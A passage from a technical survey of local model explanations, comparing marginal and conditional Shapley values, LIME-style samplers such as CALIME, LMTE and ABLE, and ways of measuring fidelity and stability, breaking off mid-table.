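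Borgonovo and colleagues' random forest for the same data was much less affected. A forest averages prices from its training data, so it can't predict −1,000 for any house, but it can still be wrong in less obvious ways. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) found that shuffling correlated columns could badly mislead users about random forests and neural networks, while linear models gave accurate results. Its simulated data followed a linear rule, which a linear model extends correctly beyond the data. The damage therefore depends on how the black box extrapolates. An analyst can check this by plotting its predictions for synthetic rows beside those for real rows, as Borgonovo and colleagues did.

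Marginal explanations can also miss a model's dependence on a sensitive column. Frye and colleagues showed that two models can agree on nearly all real rows while their marginal values indicate that sex matters in only one. Conditional values were similar for both models. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), which two of Janzing's co-authors helped to write, agrees that a model's behaviour outside the data can make explanations highly misleading, and restricts the marginal calculation to the data manifold.

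### Credit for a column the model ignores

Janzing and colleagues' objection to conditional sampling fits in a very small example. The black box is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores the second column. Both columns are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they always agree. For the test point (1, 1), the expected predictions are:

| Known columns | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
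| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under conditional sampling, learning $x_2$ first raises the expected prediction by 0.5, because it reveals $x_1$, but learning it after $x_1$ changes nothing. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is the average of these two changes, 0.25, and the value of $x_1$ is also 0.25. Under marginal sampling, the Shapley values are 0.5 for $x_1$ and zero for $x_2$.

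The causal argument rests on the difference between a person's real characteristics and the values entered into the model. A person's age may influence their education, but changing the age field leaves the education field unchanged, and only the fields cause the output. To find the effect of one field, an analyst should therefore set its value and draw the others without conditioning on it. This requires no knowledge of how age and education are related in the world.

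They also ran experiments on linear models, taking a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its value's distance from the mean. Marginal values came closer to this than conditional values did. But in a linear model the marginal value is that same product, so the experiments illustrate their position without testing it.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same effect in real data. They trained a lasso regression on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used three of the ten columns. Conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven. Somebody checking the model for discrimination could wrongly conclude that it used one of those seven. Conditioning on the raw data also fails when values are rare. If each of a patient's measurements is unique in the table, only that patient's own row matches any of them,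 and all ten columns get equal credit.

Whether credit for an unused column is a mistake depends on what the reader means by influence. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the indirect influence debate. Conditional values measure the information a column carries about the prediction, even if the model gets that information from another column. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) give an example where this could be useful. They trained a linear model of mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist size, then included body mass index in the explanation. It received credit because it is correlated with the columns in the model. The same method could show that a model that excludes a sensitive column still depends on it through others.

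The objection applies only partly to LIME's kind of surrogate. If the black box is linear and two columns are correlated but not identical, least squares on realistic rows still gives a column the black box ignores a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. In Janzing and colleagues' example the columns are identical, so a ridge regression would split the weight between them, as it can with VAE samples. The surrogate can also give weight to an ignored column when it leaves out the column that matters, or when the black box is nonlinear and the surrogate is linear.

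Another drawback of realistic rows is that the resulting explanations can't show what a model does with a typing error, a forged application or a kind of customer the bank has never had. This is because, as Frye and colleagues note, conditional values are identical for any two models that make the same predictions on the data, which they count as an advantage.

### Estimating conditional values with TabPFN

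Conditional sampling also needs an estimate of how the columns depend on one another, and any errors in that estimate carry over to the explanation, as *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes. Olsen and Christensen tried to improve the estimate with TabPFN in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). This neural network is pre-trained on more than 100 million artificial datasets, and it takes a new table as input and makes predictions from it without further training.

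Their main method uses real rows instead of generating new ones, so the black box is never run on an impossible applicant. An analyst runs the black box on the real rows, then has TabPFN predict the outputs from age alone, from age and income, and so on. These predictions estimate the conditional expectation $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$, which is the best prediction of the black box's output from the columns in $S$, as measured by squared error. The drawback is the number of column sets, which is $2^d$ for $d$ columns, or 16,384 for 14 columns.

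Olsen and Christensen first used simulated data with eight Gaussian columns and correlations between neighbouring columns of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. The black box was a smooth additive model with interactions, trained on 1,000 rows. They explained 250 of its predictions, for which the true Shapley values were known. TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods. Methods that assumed a Gaussian or similar distribution did better still, but the data fitted their assumptions, and they did notably worse when it didn't.

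For real data, where the true values are unknown, the study used the average squared gap between the black box's output and the estimated expectation:

$$\mathrm{MSE}_v = \operatorname*{average}_{S,\,i}\;\big(f(x_i) - \hat v(S, x_i)\big)^2$$

The table compares marginal sampling, TabPFN's best version, and a separate random forest for each set of columns. The two Abalone rows are for the same shellfish data, first without its categorical column and then with it.

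| Dataset | Average correlation of numerical columns | Marginal sampling | TabPFN | Random forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 7 columns | 0.89 | 8.679 | 1.135 | 1.239 |
| Abalone, 8 columns | 0.89 | 9.144 | 1.142 | 1.259 |
| Diabetes | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.125 | 0.143 |
| Wine | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.129 | 0.071 |
| Adult | 0.06 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.027 |

TabPFN scored best on the first three datasets. On the larger Abalone table, it took about four minutes. The previous best method, a variational autoencoder, took about 12 hours on different hardware. Random forests did better than TabPFN on Wine and Adult, where the black boxes were also made of decision trees. Even with a single pass per prediction, TabPFN took about 11 hours to explain 162 predictions on Adult.

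These scores can't settle the dispute. The conditional expectation is by definition the quantity that minimises $\mathrm{MSE}_v$, so marginal sampling was bound to score worse wherever columns are correlated. The study shows that conditional values have become easier to compute, but it leaves open whether explanations should use them.

### POMELO's realistic images

POMELO puts realistic samples into LIME itself, but its experiments cover only images. It alters the whole image with a generative model, instead of switching off separate patches, and then measures how much each patch changed. In the experiments, a neural network classified hair colour in photographs of celebrities.

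Ademi and colleagues used the network's internal features to measure how far each sampler's images were from the training photographs. Lower scores meant more typical images, and unaltered photographs scored 413. One generative model, a normalizing flow, scored 398, and a diffusion model scored 415. Images with blacked-out patches scored 717, worse than pictures from an unrelated dataset, which scored 640. However, replacing each patch with its average colour scored 423, so a very simple sampler did almost as well as the diffusion model. The flow's images were on average more typical than real photographs, which suggests that the score depends on how ordinary a face is as well as how realistic it is.

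POMELO's explanations overlapped more with the regions that people had marked as hair. This matches what a reader would expect, but as Ademi and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the network used those regions. If every blond celebrity had blue eyes, the generative model would change hair and eyes together, and the explanation would highlight both. They say that POMELO explains the model and the data distribution together, and suggest using it to find spurious correlations. Similarly, an explanation for a table could attribute a prediction to both age and years in the job when the black box uses only one of them.

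### Matching the samples to the purpose

Chen and colleagues argue that neither kind of sampling is right in general, and they tested one use for each. In the loan test, they trained a logistic regression on LendingClub data, ranked each applicant's columns by Shapley value, and set the columns to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the Shapley values came from marginal sampling. This result almost follows from the formula for a linear model, because a column's marginal Shapley value is the effect of moving that column to its average. The test also assumes that an applicant can change one column without affecting the rest.

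Their other test was to find which 40 of 1,000 genes affected a simulated drug response. Conditional values found more of the 40 than marginal values did, because the lasso model had picked one gene from each correlated group and left out others that were equally informative. Marginal values did about as well with a model that spread its coefficients across correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

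A refused applicant who asks what the bank's model responded to needs an explanation based on rows in which the columns vary separately. The sampler for a local surrogate can often produce such rows without making many absurd ones. It can add a little independent noise to the applicant's own row, whereas marginal Shapley values substitute values from the whole table. The noisy rows still resemble a real person's unless two columns are very tightly linked. This approach works less well for tree-based models, whose output may not change when the inputs change so little.

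If the applicant asks what would happen after a real change, such as two more years in the job, the other columns should change as they would in reality. This calls for a causal graph, because correlation alone doesn't show whether changing one column would affect another. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows that when two columns are correlated only through a common cause, changing one doesn't affect the other, so the causal Shapley values equal the marginal ones. They equal the conditional ones when the two columns influence each other.

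An auditor who suspects that a model has found a proxy for sex needs realistic rows that include sex, even though the model never receives it. Sex should be the surrogate's only input, because its coefficient may be close to zero if the surrogate also includes the columns the model uses. Realistic rows also suit a scientist or risk manager who wants to know which columns carry information about the outcome, provided the model predicts the outcome well. Testing how the model handles errors and fraud requires unrealistic rows, unlike any the bank has seen.

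None of these choices guarantees that people who read the explanations will make better decisions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases with one of eight kinds of Shapley value or none. Conditional values raised the odds of reporting greater confidence by 58%, but none of the eight kinds improved accuracy. Reviewers found the explanations clearest when the software drew every missing column independently, which is the least realistic of the data-based methods.

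Software defaults have moved towards marginal sampling. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree-based models, use it unless the user chooses otherwise. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* asks authors to state whether they compute marginal or conditional attributions. Papers that use LIME with a new sampler should do the same, because readers can't tell from the coefficients alone whether a feature received credit because the model uses it or because it is correlated with features the model uses.

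## Measuring fidelity when each sampler defines its own neighbourhood

Whether or not the synthetic rows are realistic, they are useful only if the surrogate fitted to them behaves like the black box. Papers usually measure this fidelity in one of three ways. Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the evaluation rows, $f$ the black box and $g$ the surrogate. If both return classes, *label agreement* is the share of rows on which they match:

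$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(z_i)=g(z_i)]$$

If both return numbers, the *standardised RMSE* divides the root-mean-square error by the standard deviation of the black box's outputs. $R^2$ contains the same information:

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i \big(f(z_i)-g(z_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(f(z_i)-\bar f\,\big)^2}}, \qquad R^2 = 1 - E^2$$

where $\bar f$ is the black box's average output on these rows. A standardised RMSE of 0.5 is therefore an $R^2$ of 0.75. Above 1, $R^2$ is negative, and predicting $\bar f$ for every row would work better than the surrogate.

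All three measures depend on the rows as well as the surrogate. When nearly all of them belong to one class, even a constant surrogate gets a high label agreement. $R^2$ gives a constant surrogate no credit, but it changes with the spread of the rows. Take a black box with one column, $f(x) = x + x^2$, and a test point at 0, where the slope is 1. With many Gaussian rows of standard deviation $s$ around 0, least squares gives $g(x) = x + s^2$, and

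$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{2}\,s^2, \qquad R^2 = \frac{1}{1+2s^2}$$

| $s$ | Slope in the explanation | RMSE | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The explanation is the same each time and correctly gives the slope at the test point. Only the width of the neighbourhood differs, yet $R^2$ goes from poor to nearly perfect.

Most papers score each method on rows from its own sampler, so a method can score higher because its rows are easier to fit. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) still measures LIME's fidelity by its $R^2$ on LIME's own perturbed rows. This checks fairly whether one surrogate fits, but it can't rank two samplers. Comparing two surrogates is easier because both can use the same rows. *SymTorch* (2026), for example, compares LIME with a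 nonlinear alternative on held-out points from a single neighbourhood.

### How much of LMTE's gain comes from its sampler

LMTE replaces both LIME's sampler and its linear surrogate. Lahiri and Edakunni also fitted their linear model trees to rows sampled by LIME, which helps separate the effects of the two changes. They explained 25 predictions of a random forest on each of seven datasets, with 500 synthetic rows per prediction. They turned LIME's binning off and centred its samples on the test point. The figures below are average label agreement for the first four datasets (higher is better) and median standardised RMSE for the last three (lower is better).

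| Dataset | Linear surrogate, LIME's rows | Tree, LIME's rows | Tree, CTGAN's rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Breast | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Banknote | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Pima | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Forest fires | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Abalone | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Auto MPG | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

On the classification datasets, changing the surrogate raised average agreement from 0.90 to 0.98. Changing the sampler as well raised it only to 0.985. For regression, CTGAN's rows gave much lower error on Auto MPG, higher error on Abalone and almost the same error on forest fires. Most of LMTE's advantage over LIME in this test therefore comes from its tree surrogate.

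Even the tree's advantage may be smaller than it looks, because all these scores are computed on the surrogate's training rows. A tree with up to 16 leaves can overfit 500 rows more easily than a linear model.

Lahiri and Edakunni then tested each surrogate on the other method's rows:

| Dataset | Tree from CTGAN's rows, tested on LIME's | Linear surrogate from LIME's rows, tested on CTGAN's |
|---|---|---|
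| Hearts | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Breast | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Banknote | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Pima | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Forest fires | 14.29 | 1.17 |
| Abalone | 1.70 | 1.71 |
| Auto MPG | 1.20 | 0.89 |

They report that LIME's surrogate transfers better than the tree, which it did on five datasets, though the tree was slightly ahead on Hearts and Abalone. They conclude that CTGAN's rows represent the area around the test point with less noise. This doesn't follow, because a difference in neighbourhood width could produce the same pattern. If LIME's rows spread further than CTGAN's, the tree has to predict outside the region it learned from, while the linear surrogate mostly predicts inside its own.

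The forest fire result fits this explanation. A random forest can't predict a value outside the range of its training data, but a linear model's predictions in a leaf have no such limit. A median of 14.29 over 25 predictions means that for at least 13 of them, the tree's error was more than 14 times the spread of the black box's outputs.

However, poor transfer doesn't prove that the coefficients are wrong. In the $x + x^2$ example, the surrogate fitted at $s = 1$ has exactly the right slope, but its $R^2$ on rows with $s = 0.1$ is about −95. This is because its intercept is too high by 0.99, while the black box's outputs on those rows have a standard deviation of only 0.10.

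In the same paper, Lahiri and Edakunni also compared complete methods on three datasets, which gives some idea of how synthetic scores relate to real data. They scored each method on its own 500 synthetic rows and measured the precision of each explanation's rule on rows that appear to come from the datasets themselves. For LMTE, precision is how often the surrogate's class matched the black box's among rows that satisfied the rule. For LORE, it is how often the black box gave such rows the test point's class.

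| Dataset | LORE, own synthetic rows | LORE, rule precision | LMTE, own synthetic rows | LMTE, rule precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Adult | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| COMPAS | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

LORE's genetic sampler, whose rows Lahiri and Edakunni describe as noisy and scattered, had the highest fidelity on its own rows in all three datasets. LORE's precision on COMPAS was 0.13, low enough that something may have gone wrong in the test. Part of the drop for both methods is expected, because the rules covered between 20% and 64% of the data, far more than a small neighbourhood would. The two tests also used different random forests. Even so, a score near 1 on synthetic rows didn't guarantee close agreement elsewhere.

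### Two tests of CALIME on the same tumour data

Cinquini and Guidotti kept LIME's surrogate and changed only how the rows are produced. They scored each surrogate by its $R^2$ on the rows that trained it:

| Dataset | LIME | CALIME | CTGAN sampler | DLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 0.657 | 0.661 | 0.643 | 0.608 |
| Wine-red | 0.489 | 0.683 | 0.625 | 0.611 |
| Statlog | 0.398 | 0.453 | 0.446 | 0.413 |
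| Wdbc | 0.650 | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.705 |

CALIME scored highest on every dataset, though only just on banknote. Both the CTGAN sampler and DLIME scored below LIME on banknote, although the paper's text states that all the methods beat LIME. CALIME's lead on wdbc also depends on the settings. For a neural network and explanations of 30 columns, Cinquini and Guidotti report 0.44 for LIME and 0.41 for CALIME.

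CALIME's rows may be easier to fit because they vary in fewer independent ways than LIME's. CALIME leaves some columns at the test point's values and calculates others from their causes. DLIME has a different advantage, because a regression with many columns and few rows fits its own training data well by chance. With 30 columns and 100 rows, ordinary least squares gets an average $R^2$ of about 0.30 even if the outputs are pure noise. With 5,000 rows, the average is 0.006.

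*ABLE* tested CALIME on 18 black boxes (three kinds of neural network on each of six datasets), with 100 predictions per dataset and ten random seeds. This table averages $R^2$ over the three networks and includes two versions of ABLE, one that uses gradients (through an attack called PGD) and one that uses only queries.

| Dataset | LIME | CALIME | ABLE, gradients | ABLE, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
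| Credit default | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Breast cancer | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Mushroom | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Covertype | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Adult | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Car evaluation | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| All 18 black boxes | 0.502 | 0.612 | 0.906 | 0.831 |

The four versions of ABLE averaged between 0.83 and 0.91, and at least one of them had the highest score on 16 of the 18 black boxes, though having four versions gave ABLE more chances to come first. The query-only version, the only one that works on a true black box, beat all the other methods on 12. LIME had the highest score, 0.946, on one of the three Adult networks, and CALIME scored far below LIME on all three.

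The breast cancer data are the same 569 tumours with 30 measurements that Cinquini and Guidotti call wdbc. CALIME beat LIME by 0.08 in their test and by 0.52 in *ABLE*'s. The black boxes differed, and the settings for LIME may have too, so both figures could be correct. But the size of an improvement in one paper can't be assumed to hold in another, even for the same two methods and the same data.

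*ABLE* also evaluates each method on different rows. ABLE's own rows lie within 0.2 of the test point, while each of the other methods gets rows from its own sampler. If LIME draws standardised columns with a standard deviation of 1, its rows in a 30-column table typically lie about 5.5 from the test point. ABLE therefore has to match the black box over a much smaller region than LIME does. ABLE does at least keep its evaluation rows separate from its training rows.

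It is also unclear whether the researchers calculated $R^2$ separately for each test point or once for all of them. The printed formula sums over test points. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose the black box's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.3 between test points but only 0.02 within each neighbourhood. A useless surrogate that returns the test point's own prediction for every neighbour would have an $R^2$ of about 0 within each neighbourhood, but about 0.996 when all the neighbourhoods are pooled.

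### Sharing the evaluation rows

The obvious remedy is to score every method on the same rows. But the choice of rows can still favour one method, as Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, show with a short argument. Suppose a measure of fidelity adds up some loss $F$ over a synthetic neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}_x$:

$$\ell(w) = \sum_{z \in \mathcal{N}_x} F\big(f(z),\; f(x) + w^\top(z-x)\big)$$

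where $w$ contains the explanation's coefficients. One can always define an explanation method that chooses $w$ to minimise $\ell$, and by definition no other method can beat it. With squared loss and Gaussian rows, this unbeatable method is a form of LIME. As the rows move closer to the test point, it approaches the black box's gradient. With rows that mix the test point's values and the columns' averages, suitably weighted, it becomes SHAP. The measure therefore rewards whichever method already shares its neighbourhood.

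*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* found something similar in a benchmark of 32 datasets. One of the explanation methods it tested, feature ablation, replaces a column with its average and records the change in the prediction. One of the measures used to score the explanations also replaces columns, and checks whether the prediction changes as much as the explanation implies. On rows that all the models classified correctly, feature ablation averaged between 0.81 and 0.94 on this measure, depending on how accurate the models were, while LIME averaged between −0.08 and 0.28. The two methods scored almost the same on another measure, which removes columns in order of importance.

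*Beyond Linear Surrogates* has the same problem, although it evaluates LIME, LEMON and HF-LIME on the same 50,000 rows. These rows follow the distribution that LEMON and HF-LIME use for training, so LIME is at a disadvantage. The comparison between LEMON and HF-LIME is unaffected.

The test balls that Laugel and colleagues used depend less on any one sampler. On their two-column dataset, LIME's fidelity was much lower in small balls than in large ones. A single radius can thus favour a local or a global method, so a curve of fidelity over several radii is more informative. The shape of the evaluation distribution may matter less than its width. *ExpProof* (2025), a paper on explaining confidential models, compared LIME with a variant called BorderLIME and got similar scores whether the evaluation rows were Gaussian or uniform.

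A fair comparison of samplers could work as follows:

1. **Set real rows aside.** Do this before training the black box or any generator, and keep these rows out of the clusters that methods like DLIME use.
2. **Change only the sampler.** Use the same surrogate, the same penalty and the same number of queries throughout. As Knab and colleagues note, low fidelity can come from poor samples or from a surrogate that is too simple.
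3. **Test every surrogate on every set of rows.** These should include new rows from each sampler, balls of several radii, and the reserved real rows nearest the test point. A sampler that wins only on its own rows has probably just made its test easier.
4. **Include two simple baselines.** One is a constant prediction. The other is a surrogate fitted once to the whole table, which shows whether a local explanation adds anything.
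5. **Report the error in the black box's own units beside $R^2$.** An error of 0.01 in a probability may be harmless even if $R^2$ is low. Refitting the intercept on the evaluation rows gives a further score that isn't affected by a wrong average level, which matters little to someone who reads only the coefficients.
6. **Compare the samplers on the same test points.** The differences for individual points show whether a higher average reflects a general improvement or a few large ones.

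Real neighbours are the most relevant rows for applicants like the one who was refused, but there are few of them. With 20 neighbours and a true agreement of 0.90, the standard error for one test point is about 0.07. Averaging over 100 test points reduces it to about 0.007 if the points share no neighbours. A difference of 0.005, like the one between the two samplers in the LMTE trees, would still be hard to detect.

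An analyst also can't tell from fidelity on real neighbours whether the surrogate attributed an effect to the wrong one of two correlated columns. To detect this error, the analyst needs rows in which the two columns vary separately, or a black box whose workings are known.

### Black boxes with known answers

Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, build artificial tables for this purpose. The user chooses a distribution for each column and a *copula*, which sets how the columns depend on one another. A formula then computes the class from some of the columns, and the rest are either combinations of those columns or noise. Barr and colleagues point out that a generator that imitates real tables can't provide this ground truth, because no known formula links its columns to the outcome.

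However, a model trained on such a table may not follow the formula. When Barr and colleagues added redundant and noise columns, the SHAP values for their neural network changed substantially, although the formula stayed the same. The network may have used the redundant columns, in which case the new values could be correct. Using the formula as the black box avoids this ambiguity, but the analyst still has to decide whether the right answer is the slope at the test point or the average slope over a neighbourhood.

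Lahiri and Edakunni used shallow decision trees as black boxes and treated the columns on the test point's path as the correct ones. They counted how many of these columns each explanation ranked in its top half. The share for LMTE was 75% on Breast, 82% on Hearts and 82% on Pima, compared with 72%, 81% and 98% for LIME. A random ranking would place about half of them there. LMTE had clearly higher fidelity than LIME on these datasets, but on this test it was only slightly better on Breast and Hearts and was clearly worse on Pima.

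Akhavan Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues, in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, compared several samplers with one surrogate. Their black box ranks search results using 100 columns and is a *generalised additive model*:

$$f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_{100}(x_{100})$$

Each $f_j$ is a small neural network that sees only one column, so $f_j(x_j)$ is exactly what that column adds to the score. For 20 searches, the researchers explained the results that the model ranked second and tenth. They tried four samplers:

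- Gaussian noise added to each column of the explained row.
- Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each column's range into equal intervals and draws one value from each.
- A variant of DLIME, which keeps one cluster of the Latin hypercube rows.
- SMOTE, which interpolates between real neighbours.

They compared the columns' true and estimated rankings in two ways. *Overlap* measures how many columns the top parts of the two rankings share, combined over all cut-offs. *Rank-biased overlap* (RBO) gives more weight to the top of the rankings. These are the results with 5,000 rows, where higher is better:

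| Method | Overlap, second result | RBO, second result | Overlap, tenth result | RBO, tenth result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 2.44 | 0.20 | 2.31 | 0.19 |
| Latin hypercube | 2.46 | 0.21 | 2.31 | 0.23 |
| DLIME variant | 2.42 | 0.19 | 2.29 | 0.21 |
| SMOTE | 2.12 | 0.19 | 2.13 | 0.19 |
| LIME's own software | 1.94 | 0.19 | 1.97 | 0.20 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1.96 | 0.20 | 1.98 | 0.21 |
| Random ranking | 1.93 | 0.19 | 1.93 | 0.20 |

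The scale of the overlap figures is unclear. The printed formula would give about 50 for a random ranking of 100 columns, so only comparisons between methods are meaningful. SMOTE, the sampler that stays closest to real rows, did worst of the four on this measure. This supports the concern that correlated rows make columns harder to separate. But the black box has no interactions between columns, which favours samplers that vary each column independently.

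The RBO results are less encouraging, because no method did much better than a random ranking. LIME's own software barely beat chance on either measure. It also bins the columns, so sampling alone doesn't explain the gap between it and the four samplers.

The study's choice of ground truth may partly explain the low scores. A linear surrogate on unbinned columns estimates the slope of $f_j$ near the test point, but the ground truth is the value of $f_j$ there. If $f_j$ is 2 at the test point but its slope is zero, a perfect local surrogate would give the column no weight and score lower for it. A test that used the slope of each $f_j$ as the ground truth would suit these surrogates better.

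### Scoring explanations on real rows

Rankings also ignore the size of the coefficients. As Rawal and colleagues point out, a ranking measure gives an explanation the same score whether the true coefficients are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98. Their alternative, AXE, needs neither known answers nor synthetic rows. It tests whether the columns an explanation calls important can predict the black box's output:

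1. Take the $n$ columns with the largest coefficients in the explanation.
2. Using only those columns, find the $k$ real rows nearest the test point.
3. Predict the test point's class from the classes that the black box gave those rows.
4. Repeat for every explanation, and report how often the prediction matches the black box's.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models that rely on a sensitive column, such as sex or race, but behave differently on synthetic rows to mislead LIME or SHAP. A good measure should score an explanation that names the sensitive column above one that names a decoy. AXE did so in all ten tests. Two measures based on how the output changes when columns are perturbed failed in three and seven tests, respectively. For a German Credit model built to mislead LIME, AXE gave the correct explanation 1.00 and the one naming the decoy 0.68, while one of the perturbation measures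 gave them 0.03 and 0.15.

These models were designed to behave differently on unrealistic rows, so a measure that uses only real rows had an advantage. AXE is less local than it may seem. With $n = 1$ and income as the top column, the refused applicant's neighbours are people with similar incomes, whatever their age or loan size. As printed, the algorithm also allows the test point to be its own neighbour, so an analyst should exclude it, especially when $k$ is small.

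AXE's main weakness in comparing samplers is that it can't detect when an explanation credits the wrong one of two columns that always match. Fidelity on real neighbours has the same weakness. A sampler that varies the columns separately could identify the right one, but this wouldn't improve its AXE score.

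## Measuring stability across seeds, nearby inputs and refitted generators

Even a surrogate that matches the black box closely may be one of many that would match it equally well. Suppose the bank explains the applicant's refusal twice, and low income comes first in one explanation and loan size in the other. Any of these could be the reason:

- The random seed was new, so the sampler drew different rows.
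- The input had changed slightly, say from an income of 22,000 to one of 22,500.
- Someone had retrained the generator that produces the rows.

Researchers often use "stability" to mean consistency across seeds, nearby inputs or refitted generators. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* uses it only for consistency across seeds, and calls consistency across similar inputs "regularity".

### Comparing runs with different seeds

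The simplest check is to run the explainer 20 times on the same input and report the standard deviation of each coefficient. An income coefficient of 0.28 is dependable if its standard deviation is 0.01, but not if it is 0.15. To compare two whole explanations $\beta$ and $\beta'$, an analyst can use their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\beta,\beta') = \frac{\beta\cdot\beta'}{\lVert\beta\rVert\,\lVert\beta'\rVert}$$

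The similarity score is 1 when the two sets of coefficients are proportional, so it doesn't detect a change that doubles every coefficient. Visani (2023), in *Meaningful Insights*, adds that it requires both explanations to use the same columns, which LIME's column selection doesn't guarantee. Entering a zero for each missing column makes the comparison possible, but the score then barely changes when a column with a small coefficient drops out.

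Visani therefore proposes two indices, both averaged over pairs of runs and given as percentages. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the share of selected columns that two runs have in common. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) is how often two runs' 95% confidence intervals for the same column's coefficient overlap.

In a credit-scoring example, Visani ran LIME ten times on one borrower, with seven columns in each explanation. A bandwidth of 3 and a ridge penalty of 1 gave a VSI of 89% and a CSI of 93%. With a bandwidth of 1.3 and a penalty of 0.001, the VSI fell to 14% and the CSI to 57%. A VSI of 14% means that two runs shared about one of their seven columns, as they would if each run had picked seven at random from a table of 50.

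CSI is harder to interpret because noisy coefficients have wide intervals, which overlap easily. If the intervals have the correct width, two of them overlap about 99% of the time, whether the coefficient varies by 0.01 or by 1. CSI falls when the intervals are too narrow, which probably happens at small bandwidths because Visani's variance formula counts every row drawn, including those with almost no weight.

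With ten columns that each have a standard deviation of 1, and a bandwidth of 0.5, 5,000 weighted rows have an effective sample size of about 30. If the surrogate's errors are equally large everywhere, the intervals are roughly a tenth as wide as they should be, and two intervals for the same coefficient overlap only about a quarter of the time. A low CSI is therefore a useful warning, but a high CSI doesn't show that the coefficients vary little.

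### OptiLIME's choice of bandwidth

Visani found that as the bandwidth grows, CSI tends to rise and $R^2$ tends to fall. OptiLIME uses this pattern to choose a bandwidth for each test point. The user sets a target $\tilde R^2$, and the software searches for the bandwidth $w$ that maximises

$$\ell(w) = \begin{cases} R^2(w) & \text{if } R^2(w) \le \tilde R^2 \\ 2\tilde R^2 - R^2(w) & \text{if } R^2(w) > \tilde R^2 \end{cases}$$

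The score peaks when $R^2$ equals the target, which happens at roughly the widest kernel that still meets the target. The formula doesn't include stability, so OptiLIME relies on the wider kernel being more stable. With a target of 0.9, the search took 123 and 147 seconds for two people in a health survey.

One person's explanation needed a smaller bandwidth than the other's to reach the target of 0.9, and it had lower VSI and CSI. Visani suggests that the black box curves more around that person. The user can lower the target to get a more stable explanation, but it will then describe a wider region. OptiLIME only selects a point on this trade-off, whereas a sampler like GLIME's can improve the trade-off by drawing rows only where they carry weight.

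### Comparing nearby inputs

For a slightly different input, Cinquini and Guidotti use the *local Lipschitz estimate*. They find the five held-out rows nearest the test point $x$, explain them all, and compute

$$\mathrm{LLE}(x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{\lVert e_i - e\rVert_2}{\lVert x_i - x\rVert_2}$$

where $e$ is the explanation of $x$ and $e_i$ the explanation of its neighbour $x_i$. A lower value means that the explanation changes less per unit of distance.

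*ABLE* instead adds a little noise to the test point once and compares the five most important columns before and after, using the Jaccard index. Suppose the refused applicant's top five change from income, loan size, age, years in the job and missed payments to income, loan size, age, housing and savings. The two lists share three of the seven distinct columns they contain, so the index is 3/7, or 0.43. Sharing four columns gives 0.67, and sharing two gives 0.25. The index ignores signs, sizes and order within the top five, and it can fall from 1 to 0.67 when two nearly tied columns swap fifth and sixth place.

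### Two verdicts on CALIME

Cinquini and Guidotti found that CALIME, their causal sampler, was more stable than LIME when more than four features were perturbed, but LIME was at least as stable with four or fewer. In their algorithm, this number is the number of columns in the explanation. They used random forests and neural networks on three datasets with only continuous columns.

*ABLE* reports the opposite. Over 18 neural networks, the mean Jaccard index was 0.435 for CALIME, 0.878 for LIME and 0.903 for GLIME. CALIME's 18 separate results average 0.462 rather than 0.435, but the gap remains large. The versions of ABLE averaged 0.901 to 0.932, with the query-only version lowest and just behind GLIME.

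These are the averages by dataset. The last column is the expected index for two random sets of five columns.

| Dataset | Columns | LIME | GLIME | CALIME | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default | 23 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
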